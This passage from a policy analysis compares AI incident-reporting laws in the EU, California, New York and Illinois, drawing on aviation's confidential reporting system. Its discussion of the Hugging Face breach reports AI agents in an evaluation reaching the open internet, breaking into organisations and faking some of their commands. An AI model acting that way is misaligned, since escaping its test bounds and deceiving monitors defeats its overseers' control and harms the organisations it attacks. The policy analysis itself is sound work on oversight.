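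- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act originally set its own thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. KPMG lists similar triggers for all three states.

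| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | EU AI Office | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers, and sometimes users, of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities | No duty to publish |
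| California, SB 53 | Developers of models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | As in California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | No duty to publish reports |
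| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Similar to California | Reportedly 72 hours | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the law | Unclear |

The Illinois deadline comes from Tech Jack Solutions, which described the bill before the governor signed it, so the final text may differ.

Developers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. A developer that signs the code must update its first report of an incident every four weeks, send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep the records for at least five years (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Companies that refuse to sign, such as Meta, must demonstrate compliance in another adequate way (METR, 2026).

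Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Most reporting under Article 73 will therefore begin after those dates. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, so it matters more than Article 73 for foundation models.

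The American laws differ more in enforcement than in what they cover. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. New York can fine repeat offenders $3 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York's regulators can also write detailed rules, but in California only the legislature can change the law's definitions. California requires every frontier developer to report incidents but fines only those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

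### One breach, two answers

The Hugging Face breach was an early test of these definitions. California's government said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Legal scholar Maarten Herbosch concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the breach was reportable in the EU, but that future incidents may not be.

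Three of California's four reporting triggers clearly weren't met, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The fourth, deception, is a closer call because METR found that agents had faked some of their commands. But a developer would have to report deception only if it materially increased catastrophic risk. California also makes an exception for some tests, and this evaluation was designed to measure how well the models could attack. The EU's definition has no such exception, and it covers serious harm to property, which a company can suffer even if nobody is hurt.

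In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked two state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He wanted developers to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including hacks like these. OpenAI had already made a similar proposal, that California require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That wording would have covered the breaches at Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal.

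A wider trigger would not help with incidents that nobody has noticed, because California's 15-day deadline starts at discovery. Such a deadline would have halved the 30 days OpenAI took to tell Australia what it had found, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents, so reports from outsiders matter too. California's reporting portal is open to the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, says that the state "shall" review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public.

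### Would the reports give an incident rate?

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that one purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence for later policy. It argues that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law as it stands probably won't produce the most useful number, incidents per unit of use.

The threshold for reporting is very high, so there will be few reports, and small counts can vary a lot by chance. If California received two reports one year and four the next, the doubling would mean little. Even if the average stayed at two a year, about 14% of years would have four or more reports. An increase from 200 to 400 would almost never happen by chance.

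The laws also do not require developers to report how much people use their models. Without those figures, even a regulator that received every incident report could not calculate an incident rate like the one for driverless cars.

Few outsiders will see even the number of incidents reported. Under the EU's rules, reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues find no requirement that anyone combine or publish them. California will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025). No official summary from any of these systems seems to have appeared yet, and California's first is not yet due. California's expert report had suggested a public registry of AI incidents, like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel.

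Regulators would also have to agree on what to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. The Hugging Face breach could count as one incident, because there was one victim, or as about 700, because that many agents took part. Either count is defensible, but regulators have to divide it by a matching measure of use. If they count agents that misbehaved, they should divide by the number of agents that ran, and if they count breached organisations, they might divide by the number of evaluations.

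Developers could supply most of the missing data with little effort. Large developers already send California regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. They could add the number of agent tasks and conversations, and a count of failures below the reporting threshold. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 evaluation runs shows that a developer can produce such a number. Companies may regard usage as a trade secret, but a regulator could publish industry totals, or each company's growth since a base year, and still show whether the failure rate was rising.

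### What aviation does differently

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics in the United States can report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA can't punish them. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details, look for patterns and send out warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration can penalize violations, but it generally waives the penalty for an accidental one if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and accidents must be reported to government investigators.

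Trout and colleagues want a similar pair of systems for AI, with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST. They also cite a medical project that pooled malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices, which helped to sharply reduce deaths.

Voluntary reporting could catch events that no current law covers. Metz and Stone report, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, that OpenAI knew by late May that its agents were reaching the open internet. Nobody outside the company had yet been harmed, so this was a near miss at most. If an engineer had described it to a neutral body, other developers could have checked their own test environments before July. Anthropic did not know that its models had already broken into at least one company by then.

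Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI incidents than in aviation. A report that a pilot nearly landed on the wrong runway could have come from any of thousands of people. Only a few companies run a thousand agents at once on an unreleased model, so a report detailed enough to be useful would reveal which one sent it. Anonymous reporting would work better for the many businesses that use agents, since almost any of them could have reported that a coding agent deleted a database.

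Confidential reporting would not produce an incident rate, because the number of voluntary reports depends on how willing people are to write them. Aviation accident rates are calculated by dividing the number of compulsory reports by hours flown. Aviation's confidential system explains why things go wrong, but a regulator needs separate figures to know how often they do. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which looks at nine incident reporting systems in dangerous industries, likewise makes the purpose of reporting one of the main choices in its framework.

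### Objections to wider duties

Wider reporting duties cost money, and short deadlines make this worse. Tech Jack Solutions notes that European companies must already report a breach of personal data within 72 hours, but that they have no comparable way to detect and classify AI incidents. Reporting also takes time from a team that has just discovered a break-in and needs to respond to it. Staged reporting reduces much of this burden. The European Commission's template at first requires little more than what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause for the final report. California lets developers amend their reports.

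A vague definition of an incident could defeat the purpose of a reporting law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for frontier AI, compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers compulsory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to prefer reporting to fixed technical requirements, but a reporting law also needs a definition that someone can apply on the day of the incident.

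Too many reports can be as useless as too few. Sidhu and colleagues describe a debate over whether to report only serious incidents or every incident and near miss. Supporters of broader reporting argue that harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total. But if near misses included every request that a safety classifier blocked, the hypothetical service with 10 million requests a day would file about 51,000 reports daily at its narrow setting, too many for anyone to read and nearly all about harmless requests. A regulator could instead require full reports when a system has crossed a boundary it was not supposed to cross, such as reaching the internet from an isolated test, and totals for everything else.

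Legal risk is harder to deal with. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its products lack adequate safeguards. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026) links the suit to the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI knew of its own role, so OpenAI could hardly have kept that role quiet for long. But a company that finds a break-in no victim has noticed may see the lawsuit as a reason not to disclose it.

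California's fines may be too small to change a company's decision about whether to disclose an incident. If the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the state will discover a concealed incident, the maximum fine of $1 million has an expected cost of $200,000. Disclosure could lead to a lawsuit that costs far more. SB 53's whistleblower protections raise the chance that the state finds out, and higher fines would also help.

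Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk of reporting an incident while still holding companies liable for the harm. American law keeps accident investigators' reports out of civil suits for damages over plane crashes, although victims can still sue and prove the same facts with other evidence. A similar rule for AI would stop victims from using a company's incident report as evidence against it. The rule would protect a company less if nobody else knew about the incident, because victims could learn from the report whom to sue.
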